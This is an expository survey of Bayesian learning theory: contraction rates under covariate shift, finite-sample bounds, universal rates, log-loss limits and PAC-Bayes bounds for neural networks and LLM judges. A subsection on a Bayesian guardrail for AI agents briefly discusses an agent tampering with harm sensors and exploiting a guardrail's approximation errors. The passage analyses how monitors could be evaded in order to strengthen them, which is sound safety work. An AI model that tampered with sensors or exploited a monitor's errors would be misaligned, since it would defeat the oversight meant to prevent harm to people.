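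However, the *rate* may be much slower. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, derives rates from how much of the new distribution lies where training inputs are sparse. The rate depends on the average of p(x)^(−γ) over new inputs, where p is the density of the training inputs. The largest γ that keeps this average finite limits the exponent. For example, suppose the inputs are numbers above 1, with density 3/x⁴ in training and 1/x² after the shift, so that large inputs become much more common. The average is finite only for γ below 1/4. For a bounded function with bounded slope, the guaranteed squared error then shrinks roughly like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−2/3) without the shift. Reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data instead of about 32 times. These rates are for a nearest-neighbour method, not a Bayesian one.

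A bound on the largest error anywhere, instead of the average, would protect against any shift among inputs that training covers, but such bounds tend to be weaker. Giné and Nickl (2011), in *Rates of Contraction for Posterior Distributions in L^r-Metrics*, bound the largest error in an estimated density. For α = 1 their rate is n^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors, while the Hellinger rate is n^(−1/3). They conjecture, but have not proved, that their rates cannot be substantially improved outside special cases. *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities Based on Orthogonal Polynomials* bounds the largest error over all inputs and outcomes, also at a slower rate, provided the density of training inputs is above a fixed positive level everywhere.

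If training never produces some kind of input, contraction in a training-weighted distance implies nothing about accuracy on that kind of input, even in the limit. If the training images contained no snow, the classifier above would be at distance zero from the truth and still be wrong about every snowy image. Stronger assumptions can justify predictions on inputs unlike those in training. For example, a learner who knows that the true function is a straight line can estimate it from inputs between 0 and 1 and extrapolate to 5. For functions known only to be smooth, *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) notes that training data help at a new point only if some training inputs lie close to it.

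The relation between inputs and labels can also change, as it did when somebody swapped the coin in the first section. If the new distribution is at total variation distance s from the old one, the forecast is within t + s of the new distribution by the triangle inequality, and the excess risk is at most 2B(t + s). More training data from the old distribution can reduce t but not s. When the heads probability changes from 0.65 to 0.30, s is 0.35, so even for a perfect forecast of the old coin the bound on excess classification error is 0.70, compared with an actual excess of 0.40.

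## Why does a contraction rate not bound the error at a given sample size?

The theorem of Ghosal and colleagues is stated as a limit, but its proof is a chain of inequalities that each hold at a fixed n. The proof takes the limit only at the end, so we can stop just before that step and get a bound for, say, 1,000 observations.

### The bound inside the proof

Suppose the three conditions of Theorem 2.1 hold at one particular n, with radius εₙ and constant C, and that nεₙ² is at least 1. Take the posterior probability of all models farther than M × εₙ from P0, and average it over data sets. The steps in Ghosal and colleagues show that this average is at most

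1/(nεₙ²) + 2 exp(−2nεₙ²) + 2 exp(−(C + 3)nεₙ²)

provided that M is at least √((C + 4)/K). The first term, which comes from the bound on the denominator, dominates the other two. K is the constant in the error probabilities of the tests, exp(−Knd²), and it determines the radius.

The inequalities Ghosal and colleagues use give K = 1/8, not the 1/2 they state. A test can separate P0 from a convex set of models at Hellinger distance d with error probabilities of at most exp(−nd²/2). The balls in the proof are centred at distance d from P0, but their nearest models may be only d/2 away, so the bound becomes exp(−n(d/2)²/2) = exp(−nd²/8).

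With C = 1, M is then √40, or about 6.3. The figures below use this value for a model class with the rate εₙ = n^(−1/3). The bound on excess classification error is twice the radius, as in the previous section, and does not account for the posterior mass outside the ball.

| Observations | Hellinger radius | Bound on excess classification error | Bound on average mass outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
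| 1,000 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0126 | 0.001 |

The distance between two distributions is at most 1.41, so a radius of 0.63 rules out some models but not many. The corresponding bound on classification error is useless because it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. With fewer than 90 observations, the ball contains every distribution. Reducing the bound on excess error to 0.1 requires about two million observations. Working in total variation doesn't help. On the scale from 0 to 2 that Ghosal and colleagues use, K falls to 1/32 and M rises to 12.6, which at 1,000 observations gives a radius of 1.26, or 0.63 on the scale from 0 to 1.

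Ghosal and colleagues did not intend their proof to bound the error at a given sample size. After showing that some posteriors contract at the best possible rate, they remark that their arguments "have nothing to say about the best possible constants". Some of the looseness is easy to remove. The entropy condition lets us cover the distant models with balls of radius εₙ, much smaller than those in the proof. Every model in such a ball is at least (M − 1)εₙ from P0, and M = 1 + √10, about 4.2, is then enough. At 1,000 observations, the contraction radius Mεₙ drops to 0.42 and the bound on excess error to 0.83. This is still worse than the bound for guessing between two labels at random, which has an excess error of at most 0.5.

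### A true model with little prior weight

Even with better constants, nobody could check the prior mass condition at a given n without knowing at least something about P0, because the condition concerns a neighbourhood of P0.

Suppose a coin's true heads probability is 0.6. The learner's prior gives this coin a weight of w and gives a fair coin the rest. On average, each flip adds

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201

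to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the true coin and the fair one. The two hypotheses draw level when the total reaches about ln(1/w). If w is 10⁻⁶, this takes about 690 flips. If w is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it takes about 11,400. Until shortly before then the learner forecasts heads with a probability close to 0.5 and has an excess log loss of 0.020 per flip. Afterwards learning is quick, and the posterior weight of the true coin typically goes from 50% to 99% in another 230 flips.

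For both learners, the posterior weight of the true coin tends to 1 with probability one. The exponential rate is also the same, since the odds grow on average by the same factor per flip. But dividing w by 10 delays learning by 114 flips, so we can choose a w that delays it beyond any sample size. The theorem's prior mass condition takes even longer to apply. With εₙ = n^(−1/3) and C = 1, it holds permanently only from about 2,600 flips for the first learner and 12 million for the second.

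The learner has no excess error under zero-one loss here, because any weight on the 0.6 coin makes it guess heads. If the rival coin has a heads probability of 0.49 instead, the learner guesses tails for roughly the first 470 flips or the first 9,400, with an excess error of 0.20.

An inequality with explicit constants does exist for this kind of example. Birgé (2014), in *About the non-asymptotic behaviour of Bayes estimators*, considers a prior on a list of models, one of which is true and has weight w. For any δ > 0, the probability that a rival's likelihood reaches δw times that of the true model is at most

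ρⁿ / √(δw)

where ρ is the affinity between the two models, 0.9949 for the coins of 0.6 and 0.5. When the rival's likelihood stays below that level, the true coin has a posterior weight of at least 1 − δ. To guarantee a weight of 0.95 with probability 0.95, the inequality requires about 2,250 flips for the first learner and 23,600 for the second. A normal approximation puts the numbers actually needed at about 1,450 and 13,500, so the inequality is accurate to within a factor of two.

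Learners know their own priors but not which model is true, so they don't know w, the prior weight of the true model. If there are only two possible coins, a learner can calculate the bound for each and use the larger number. But on an infinite list the weights must become arbitrarily small, so the inequality gives no single n that works for every model.

### One guarantee for a whole class

A learner who doesn't know P0 can still ask for a *uniform* bound, one that holds for every P0 in some class. The prior that Ghosal and colleagues build from upper functions, described two sections ago, can give such a bound. The same lower bound on prior probability holds for a suitable neighbourhood of every density in the class, so the same constants work for all of them.

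A bound on the error at a given sample size requires an assumption about the class of functions. The earlier example limited the slope of functions on an interval to 1. If we raise the limit to 1,000, a staircase that follows such a function equally closely needs steps a thousand times narrower. The entropy at a given radius becomes a thousand times larger, and the radius that balances entropy against nε² becomes ten times larger. The rate is n^(−1/3) for both classes, but the second needs a thousand times as much data to reach the same radius. A finite sample cannot establish which limit is right, because a function may have a steep stretch between two neighbouring observations.

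Without such an assumption, no classification method has an error rate that holds for every distribution, even when the labels are free of noise. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) cites a theorem of Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi to this effect. For any learning method and any sequence R(n) that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution of inputs, with noise-free labels, under which the method's expected error is at least R(n) for infinitely many n. This applies to Bayesian methods with any prior. Under mild conditions, there are still methods whose error tends to zero for every noise-free distribution.

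Suppose infinitely many items have different probabilities of appearing, and somebody labels each one by flipping a coin. The learner can do no better than chance on items that have not appeared yet, so the expected error is at least half their total probability. We can choose the items' probabilities so that this total shrinks as slowly as we like. If it shrinks like 1/ln n, halving the error requires squaring the number of examples, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. Since the error is this large on average over all labellings, some fixed labelling must make it large again and again as the number of examples grows, so the result doesn't depend on the labels being random.

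The theorem is consistent with the contraction results, whose conditions exclude such cases. A class that contains every labelling of an infinite list has infinite entropy if enough items can come up. A prior over this class can satisfy the sieve condition only by giving most of the class very little weight, and the truth may be in the part given little weight.

### Uniform and universal rates

The worst distribution for 1,000 examples need not be the worst for a million, and a uniform bound has to cover both. Bousquet and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic. In practice the source of the data stays the same while people collect more of it, and experiments since the early 1990s have found errors that fall much faster than uniform theory predicts. They therefore study *universal* rates. A class of classifiers is universally learnable at rate R if one method satisfies

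expected error ≤ C × R(cn) for all n

for every distribution that some classifiers in the class can predict with an error as close to zero as wanted. The constants C and c may depend on the distribution.

The universal and uniform rates can differ greatly. Suppose a learner is choosing between the correct classifier and one with error e, and always picks the wrong one unless the data have ruled it out. The wrong classifier is consistent with all n examples with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so the expected error is e(1 − e)ⁿ. This falls exponentially in n for every fixed e, so the universal rate is exponential. But the worst e for a given n is 1/(n + 1), which gives an expected error of about 0.37/n, so the uniform rate is only 1/n. Someone with 1,000 examples who doesn't know e can use only the uniform rate to bound the expected error.

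Bousquet and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial classes, there are exactly three possible universal rates: the best achievable error falls exponentially, like 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. It falls exponentially for any finite class, like 1/n for the class of classifiers that label points on a line as positive above some threshold, and arbitrarily slowly for the class of all classifiers on a continuous space. Uniform rates, by comparison, are either of order 1/n or don't tend to zero at all.

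A class can have an exponential universal rate and no uniform rate. Suppose items come in batches, with one item in the first batch, two in the second and so on. Some unknown set of items within a single batch has the label 1, and everything else has the label 0. The learner remembers every item seen with label 1 and answers 0 for all others. Whatever the true labels are, there are only finitely many items to remember, so the expected error falls exponentially. But for a learner with 1,000 examples, the relevant batch might contain a million equally likely items. If coin flips determine their labels, no method has an expected error below 0.4995 on average over the labellings, so for each method some labelling gives an expected error at least this large.

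*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves that the same three-way split of rates holds for problems with more than two labels, as long as the number of labels is bounded. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) studies the common strategy of choosing any classifier that makes the fewest errors on the training data, and finds a fourth possible rate, (ln n)/n. All these results assume that the class contains classifiers with error arbitrarily close to zero, so they don't cover noisy labels.

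Universal rates probably better describe the learning curve an engineer sees when training on more and more data from one source. Like contraction at a fixed P0, they give weaker guarantees because the constants may be unknown. A contraction theorem gives a uniform guarantee only if its constants, and the sample size from which it applies, are the same for every P0 in the class.

### Bounds with explicit constants

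For models with finitely many parameters, several papers now give contraction bounds or normal approximations that hold at a fixed sample size n. These results differ mainly in what the user has to know to apply them.

Birgé extends the inequality for lists to continuous models by covering them with small balls. One assumption limits how many small balls are needed to cover a larger one, and another limits how quickly the prior mass of a ball falls as the ball shrinks around the truth. For a bounded set of parameters and a uniform prior, the same limits often work for every possible truth, so the bound can be uniform across them. But the constants are large. At 95% confidence, the theorem applies only from about 1,300 observations, even for the simplest models it allows. The smallest radius it can give at that confidence is about 37/√n, or 0.37 at 10,000 observations, on a scale where the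 largest possible distance is 1.

Mou, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *A Diffusion Process Perspective on Posterior Contraction Rates for Parameters*, treat the posterior as the long-run distribution of a randomly moving point that tends to drift towards more probable parameters. By limiting how far the point can stray from the true parameter, they find a radius that contains at least 1 − δ of the posterior mass with probability 1 − δ. Its main term is a constant times

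√((d + ln(1/δ) + B) / (nμ))

Here d is the number of parameters, and μ measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood falls away from its peak at the true parameter. B depends on the slope of the log prior and on the true parameter. For a standard normal prior, B is a quarter of the squared distance from the prior's centre to the true parameter. A distance of 20 makes B equal to 100, which widens the radius as much as 100 extra parameters would. Computing the radius therefore requires μ and B, both of which may vary with the true parameter, and a constant factor that the paper doesn't specify. Mou and colleagues don't know whether the dependence on μ and B is the best possible.

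Other results concern the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which the posterior approaches a normal distribution. Panov and Spokoiny (2013), in *Finite Sample Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for Semiparametric Problems*, bound the error of the normal approximation at a fixed n and show how it depends on the number of parameters. In one of their examples, the theorem fails when the number of parameters approaches n^(1/3), which is 100 for a million observations. *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method* (2026) gives another non-asymptotic bound using Stein's method, a general technique for measuring how far a distribution is from a normal one.

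Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, point out that calculating Panov and Spokoiny's bound requires the true parameter, which the user is trying to learn. Their own bound can be calculated from the data, the model and the prior alone. It limits the difference between the posterior and a normal distribution centred on the posterior's peak, using the curvature of the log posterior at the peak and a limit on its third derivative nearby. Two further terms account for parameters far from the peak and usually shrink exponentially with n.

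Kasprzak and colleagues calculated the bound for a logistic regression with five coefficients. From about 1,300 data points, the bound on the error in the posterior mean was smaller than the mean itself. For the covariance, the same was true from about 3,000. The calculation requires a search for the largest third derivative, which becomes slow as the number of coefficients grows. On a laptop, computing bounds for 50 sample sizes took 9 minutes with three coefficients and more than eight hours with nine. A fast search may also miss the maximum, in which case the result is not a valid bound. With d parameters and n observations, the main term of the bound generally scales as d/√n, so n has to be large compared with d².

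This bound doesn't depend on the unknown truth because it measures the distance from the posterior to a normal curve. It doesn't limit the distance from either to P0. The stubborn skeptic of the first section has an almost perfectly normal posterior after 1,000 flips, but it is centred at 0.111 when the coin's heads probability is 0.65. Kasprzak and colleagues stress that their bound holds for data from any distribution, including one that the model doesn't contain. In one example they fit a Poisson model, which is meant for counts, to data from an exponential distribution with mean 10. Above about 250 observations, their bounds on the normal approximation's errors in the posterior mean and variance are close to the actual errors. But the posterior settles on a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 10, which gives values above 20 a probability of about 0.2%, when their true probability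 is 13.5%.

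## What can be guaranteed from a finite training set?

Some guarantees for Bayesian learning hold at every sample size and contain no unknown constants, though each makes assumptions or leaves questions open. On average over their own prior, Bayesian learners forecast at least as well as anyone else could. For a fixed truth, the prior probability of models near that truth limits the learner's total excess log loss. A PAC-Bayes bound on test error can be computed from only the training data and the prior, and it holds even if no model in the prior is true.

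### When nature draws from the learner's prior

If the data come from a model drawn from the learner's prior, then at every sample size n, no forecaster has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive distribution.

To prove this, take any training set. Across the cases that produce it, each model occurs with its posterior probability, so the next observation follows the posterior predictive distribution, m. Forecasting q instead of m raises the expected log loss by KL(m‖q), which is never negative. Since m does at least as well as q for every training set, it also does at least as well on average. The argument doesn't need a large n, independent observations or a finite number of parameters. For other losses, the same argument shows that no learner can do better on average than one who takes the action with the lowest expected loss under m.

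The price is the assumption about where the truth comes from. Compare the skeptic, whose prior is Beta(1, 8), with a rival who starts from a uniform prior. Their average excess log losses after ten flips are:

| Forecaster | Coin drawn from the skeptic's prior | Coin with heads probability 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptic | 0.024 | 0.150 |
| Rival with uniform prior | 0.042 | 0.038 |

The skeptic is guaranteed to do better than the rival on average over coins drawn from the skeptic's prior, but does about four times as badly on this coin. The rival has the same guarantee for coins drawn uniformly.

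The guarantee is also only relative to the best possible forecaster, which may itself predict poorly. When coin flips determine the labels, as in the previous section, even a learner whose prior describes this exactly can only guess the labels of items that have not appeared yet.

### A limit on total log loss

Now fix the true process Q, and let P be the learner's forecast, the average of the models weighted by the prior. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each observation given the earlier ones, so

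ln [Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ)] = sum over t of ln [Q(xₜ given the past) / P(xₜ given the past)]

Averaging both sides under Q turns the term for step t on the right into the learner's expected excess log loss at that step. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions of the whole sequence of n observations. Ryabko credits a 1988 paper with introducing this identity, a form of the chain rule, to sequence prediction.

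If the prior gives the true process a weight of w, then P(x₁, …, xₙ) is at least w × Q(x₁, …, xₙ), and the logarithm on the left is at most ln(1/w). Therefore

total expected excess log loss ≤ ln(1/w)

for every n. If a learner gives equal weight to a million models, one of which is true, w is 10⁻⁶ and the total is at most 13.8 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Over 1,000 steps the average is at most 0.0138 nats a step, and over a million steps at most 0.0000138.

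A continuous prior gives the exact truth a weight of zero, so we use the models near it instead. Suppose the observations are independent draws. For any e > 0, let B be the set of models whose KL divergence from the truth is at most e. P(x₁, …, xₙ) is at least the prior probability of B times the average probability that the models in B give to the data. Each model in B has an expected total excess of at most ne, and by Jensen's inequality, which Ghosal and colleagues used in the same way, averaging the models does not raise this limit. So

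total expected excess log loss ≤ −ln(prior probability of B) + ne

For a coin with heads probability 0.65, a learner with a uniform prior, and 1,000 flips, the best choice of e is about 1/2,000. The prior probability of B is then about 0.030, and the bound is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4.0 nats. The actual expected total is 2.8 nats, and it rises to 6.2 after a million flips. If a gambler who knows the coin's bias bets against this learner, the expected logarithm of the gambler's fortune equals this total.

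With d parameters, the prior probability of B shrinks in proportion to e^(d/2), so setting e = 1/n gives a total of (d/2) × ln n plus a constant. Each parameter therefore adds about half of ln n to the total, or 6.9 nats over a million observations. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron worked out the constant for smooth models in 1990.

Ray Solomonoff applied the idea to all computable processes. His prior gives each process a weight of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), if the true sequence is deterministic, the probabilities that a learner using this prior gives to wrong outcomes add up to at most K × ln 2 over the whole infinite sequence, or about 69 for a 100-bit program. No computer can run Solomonoff's scheme, but Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction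 of Nonbinary Sequences* extends it to arbitrary classes of processes, some of which allow computable versions.

Hutter explains the deterministic case by elimination. Suppose each model predicts one definite sequence, and the learner follows the weighted majority of the models that have made no mistakes so far. Every error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, and the true model's weight w is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/w) errors. For w = 10⁻⁶, that means at most 19 errors. A learner who instead follows the simplest surviving model may have to eliminate models one at a time, in order of simplicity. If the true model is thousandth in that order and the i-th model's weight falls like 1/i², the majority learner makes at most about 20 errors, while the learner who follows the simplest model may make 999.

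These bounds require the prior to put weight on or near the truth. On the sequence described earlier, in which each flip is the outcome the learner considers less likely, the learner loses at least ln 2 on every flip. But Ryabko notes that the average loss per step can still tend to zero for far more processes than a forecaster could merge with. A single forecaster achieves this for every stationary process, meaning a process whose probabilities stay the same over time.

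### When the losses come

A limit on the total loss does not determine when the losses occur, so an excellent record up to step n does not guarantee a good forecast at step n + 1. In an example adapted from Hutter, a learner gives a weight of 10⁻⁶ to "a billion ones, then zeros forever" and the rest to "ones forever". If the first sequence is the true one, the learner forecasts the first billion digits perfectly, then gives the first zero a probability of one in a million and incurs the entire 13.8 nats of loss at once.

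This cannot happen with independent data, but losses can still be concentrated in one part of the sequence. One learner in the previous section gave a weight of 10⁻⁶ to the true coin, which has heads probability 0.6. That learner incurs nearly all of its loss in roughly the first 690 flips. Its average loss over 1,000 flips is within the limit of 0.0138 nats, but its loss at flip 500 is about 0.020 nats, which is above that limit.

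The total does limit how many forecasts can be bad. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared total variation distance is at most half the KL divergence. With w = 10⁻⁶, the expected squared distances between the learner's one-step forecasts and the true probabilities sum to at most 6.9. So however many forecasts the learner makes, the expected number that are off by more than 0.1 is at most 691.

For independent draws from one distribution, a learner can turn the bound on the total into a bound at a chosen n. It averages the forecasts it made after 0, 1, …, n − 1 observations and uses that average for the next observation. Because KL divergence is convex in the forecast, the expected excess log loss of the average forecast is at most ln(1/w)/n. With a million equally weighted models and 1,000 observations, this bound is 0.0138 nats, which implies an excess classification error of at most 0.17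 on average over training sets.

This bound on excess risk holds for finite samples, but averaging can make the forecast worse. After 1,000 flips of the 0.6 coin, the latest forecast is usually close to 0.6, but the average of the learner's forecasts is about 0.53 because most of them were made before the learner recognized the coin.

These limits, like Birgé's inequality in the previous section, depend on the prior weight of the truth, which the learner generally doesn't know. Equal weights on a finite list avoid this problem. So does a uniform prior on a coin's bias, because it puts about the same probability near every value.

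### A guardrail based on the posterior

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI safety. An AI agent proposes actions, and a guardrail blocks any action whose probability of causing harm is too high. That probability depends on which theory of the world is true. The aim is to use the guardrail's posterior over theories to bound the probability of harm under the true theory, without knowing which one it is.

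They assume that there are countably many theories, that the true one is among them with positive prior weight, and that the guardrail can calculate the posterior. They also assume that harm is a yes-or-no event to which each theory gives a probability.

One theorem for independent observations concerns the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. From some sample size onwards, the probability of harm under this theory is at least the true probability. The theorem does not determine that sample size, so it has the same weakness as a contraction rate.

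Bengio and colleagues' result for dependent data holds at every step. The posterior weight of the true theory is w × Q(data)/P(data), where w is its prior weight. The reciprocal of this weight starts at 1/w, and its expected value under Q never increases. They compare it to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. The probability that the reciprocal ever rises by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true theory never falls below δw. For example, if w = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05, the posterior weight stays at or above 5 × 10⁻⁸ with probability at least 95%.

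The guardrail can use this to shortlist theories. It ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the shortlist at every step. The highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory is then an upper bound on the true probability.

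The shortlist is always finite but can be very long. If the leading theory has a posterior weight of one half and α is just under 5 × 10⁻⁸, the shortlist could contain nearly 14 million theories. A single theory on it that wrongly rates a harmless action as dangerous is enough to block that action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten options with random rewards. Ten unknown binary numbers determine the average rewards, giving 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start. A reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and ends the episode, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often caused an explosion.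 At intermediate values, the guardrail performed similarly to one that used the posterior predictive probability of harm.

In this experiment, the guarantee covers only very small α. The shortlist bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is zero or negative once α reaches about 0.001. In practice, the bound held much more often than guaranteed. But for large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, and most of its successes were on safer actions.

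Data cannot distinguish between some theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both give the data the same probability, so the ratio of their weights does not change. With a small enough α, the shortlist probably contains both until the recording first fails. If tampering with the sensors is harm under the true theory, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt at it.

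Bengio and colleagues say a working system still needs a limit on how overcautious the guardrail can be, and efficient ways to calculate the posterior and to find the most cautious plausible theory. A neural network could approximate both, but the theorems don't cover its errors, which an agent might learn to exploit.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes bound needs no true model. It requires only that the training examples be independent draws from the distribution on which the test error is measured. The version that Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use builds on work by David McAllester, John Langford and Matthias Seeger. With probability at least 1 − δ over the n training examples,

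kl(training error ‖ test error) ≤ [KL(posterior ‖ prior) + ln(n/δ)] / (n − 1)

The terms are as follows:

- The *prior* is any distribution over classifiers that the learner fixes before seeing the training data.
- The *posterior* is any distribution at all, chosen after seeing the data. Bayes' rule need not produce it, and the bound holds for all posteriors at once.
- Both errors are those of a randomized classifier, which draws a new model from the posterior for each prediction.
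- On the left, kl is the KL divergence between two coins whose heads probabilities are the two errors. It limits how far the test error can exceed the training error.
- On the right, KL(posterior ‖ prior) is the price of having learned from the data, and ln(n/δ) is the price of confidence.

By Pinsker's inequality, the test error is at most the training error plus the square root of half the right-hand side. This bound is easier to calculate but looser.

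Suppose there are 10,000 examples, the training error is 0.05 and δ is 0.05. The bound on test error is then:

| KL from prior to posterior, in nats | Bound on test error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.089 |
| 1,000 | 0.208 |
| 10,000 | 0.712 |

If the KL divergence is a small fraction of the number of examples, the bound is close to the training error. If it is several times the number of examples, the bound is close to 1 and therefore useless, or *vacuous*.

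A simpler bound for a list of classifiers shows where the KL term comes from. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one given classifier's test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Give each classifier its own t, chosen so that this probability equals δ times the classifier's prior weight v. The weights sum to at most one, so the chance that any classifier exceeds its margin is at most δ. Solving for t gives

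t = √([ln(1/v) + ln(1/δ)] / (2n))

For a posterior that puts all its weight on one classifier, the KL divergence from prior to posterior is ln(1/v), where v is the prior weight of the chosen classifier. The learner can look up v, so it can calculate a PAC-Bayes bound from the training data. The bound on total log loss contains a similar term, ln(1/w), but w is the prior weight of the true model, which the learner may not know.

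However, the bound covers test error, not excess risk, so it cannot show whether a better predictor exists. It also applies to the randomized classifier. For a posterior-weighted majority vote among the models, the bound on the error can be twice as large, as Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) note in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*.

### The link with Bayes' rule

The posterior in a PAC-Bayes bound can be any distribution, so we can look for the one that gives the lowest bound. Germain and colleagues start from a bound by Olivier Catoni, which is lowest when the posterior minimizes

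n × average training loss + KL(posterior ‖ prior)

If the loss is log loss, the minimizer is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. In this case, n times a model's training loss is minus the logarithm of its likelihood, so for any candidate distribution, the expression above equals the KL divergence from that candidate to the Bayesian posterior, plus a constant that depends only on the data and the prior. The divergence is zero when the candidate equals the posterior. The constant is minus the logarithm of the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the prior-weighted average of the models gives to the data.

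After the skeptic sees seven heads in ten flips, the total training loss averaged over the skeptic's posterior is 8.01 nats, and the KL divergence from prior to posterior is 2.67 nats. The sum is 10.69, and e^(−10.69) is the probability that the skeptic's prior gave to that exact sequence. Replacing the posterior with any other distribution over the coin's bias would give a larger sum. For the optimist, the two terms are 6.69 and 0.64, because seven heads in ten flips are less surprising to the optimist.

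Bayesians often compare models by marginal likelihood. Germain and colleagues see their result as explaining why this criterion favours simple models, since it balances fit against distance from the prior, as a PAC-Bayes bound does. However, *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that the KL divergence enters the log marginal likelihood directly but enters McAllester's bound under a square root. With a KL divergence of 100 nats and 10,000 examples, the penalty per example is 0.01 in the marginal likelihood and about 0.076 in McAllester's bound at 95% confidence, so the two criteria can rank models differently.

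Catoni's bound requires a bounded loss, but log loss is unbounded unless the models' probabilities are bounded away from zero. The version of the bound that leads to the Bayesian posterior also doesn't become exact as data accumulate. If log loss lies between 0 and 1 and the average training loss is 0.5, the bound tends to 0.62 even with unlimited data. A simpler version adds half the squared range of the loss, which makes it vacuous whenever the range is 2 or more. Weighting the average training loss by √n instead of n removes the gap in the limit, but the bound is then minimized by a fractional posterior, with the likelihood raised to the power 1/√n.

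### Measured bounds for neural networks

Most networks in use have more parameters than training examples, which makes bounds based only on network size vacuous. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained what they believe were the first non-vacuous numerical bounds for such networks. They trained the networks on 55,000 images to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

They first trained each network in the usual way, then replaced every weight with a normal distribution and adjusted the means and variances to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was also normal, centred on the random initial weights. A network whose weights can vary a lot without harming its accuracy has a broad posterior, which keeps the KL divergence low.

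For a network with 471,000 parameters, the KL divergence was 5,144 nats and the training error of the randomized network was 0.028. With these values, the formula gives a bound of 0.161, while the measured test error was 0.034. A network with five times as many parameters had nearly the same test error and a bound of 0.223. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, the KL divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound became vacuous, as it should, because nothing learned from random labels can help on new images.

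For language models, most recent work measures complexity by compression. If a program can reconstruct a model from a file of C bits, a suitable prior gives that model a weight of about 2^(−C), and the KL divergence is about 0.69 × C. A file with billions of parameters would be far too long, so researchers treat a pretrained model as fixed and count only the bits that describe how fine-tuning changed it. This is valid if the pretrained model is independent of the fine-tuning examples, which may not be true if the pretraining data included them.

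Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. LoRA, a standard method, adds small trainable matrices to the frozen model, and describing them takes between 0.8 and 28 million bits. The resulting generalisation bounds were vacuous in every case, even with 300,567 examples. Their variant, LoRA-GT, can train as few as one number per layer and rounds each number coarsely. For an eight-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, the numbers take 64 bits and a shared scale takes another 16.

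Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied a four-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and database queries. The bound doesn't depend on how the learner found the model, so they first trained a large LoRA "teacher", then trained a compact "student" to imitate it, with 3,984 trainable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels.

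Zhu and colleagues store these levels using a Bayesian forecaster as the code, which updates its estimates of the five levels' frequencies as it encodes the data. Four frequencies are free, so estimating them adds (4/2) × log₂ 3,984, or about 24 bits, to the code length, in line with Clarke and Barron's formula. The complete files are between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long.

For mathematics, with a 7,726-bit file and 456,285 problems, the guaranteed accuracy was about 0.11 below the measured accuracy. Of that gap, 0.09 came mainly from the length of the file and 0.02 from measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems. Across the four domains tested, the gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.11. For database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 0.56 and the measured accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.04 before fine-tuning.

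The table converts accuracies to errors. All the judges in it are versions of the same eight-billion-parameter model.

| Model and data | Training examples | Measured error | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dziugaite and Roy, digits, 471,000 parameters | 55,000 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| The same, 2.4 million parameters | 55,000 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| Lamb and colleagues, LoRA-GT, Egida | 792 | 0.158 | 0.360 |
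| The same, OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.143 | 0.265 |
| The same, Aegis | 28,984 | 0.151 | 0.178 |
| The same, BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.162 | 0.169 |
| Ordinary LoRA, BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.141 | vacuous |
| Zhu and colleagues, database queries | 2,544,390 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

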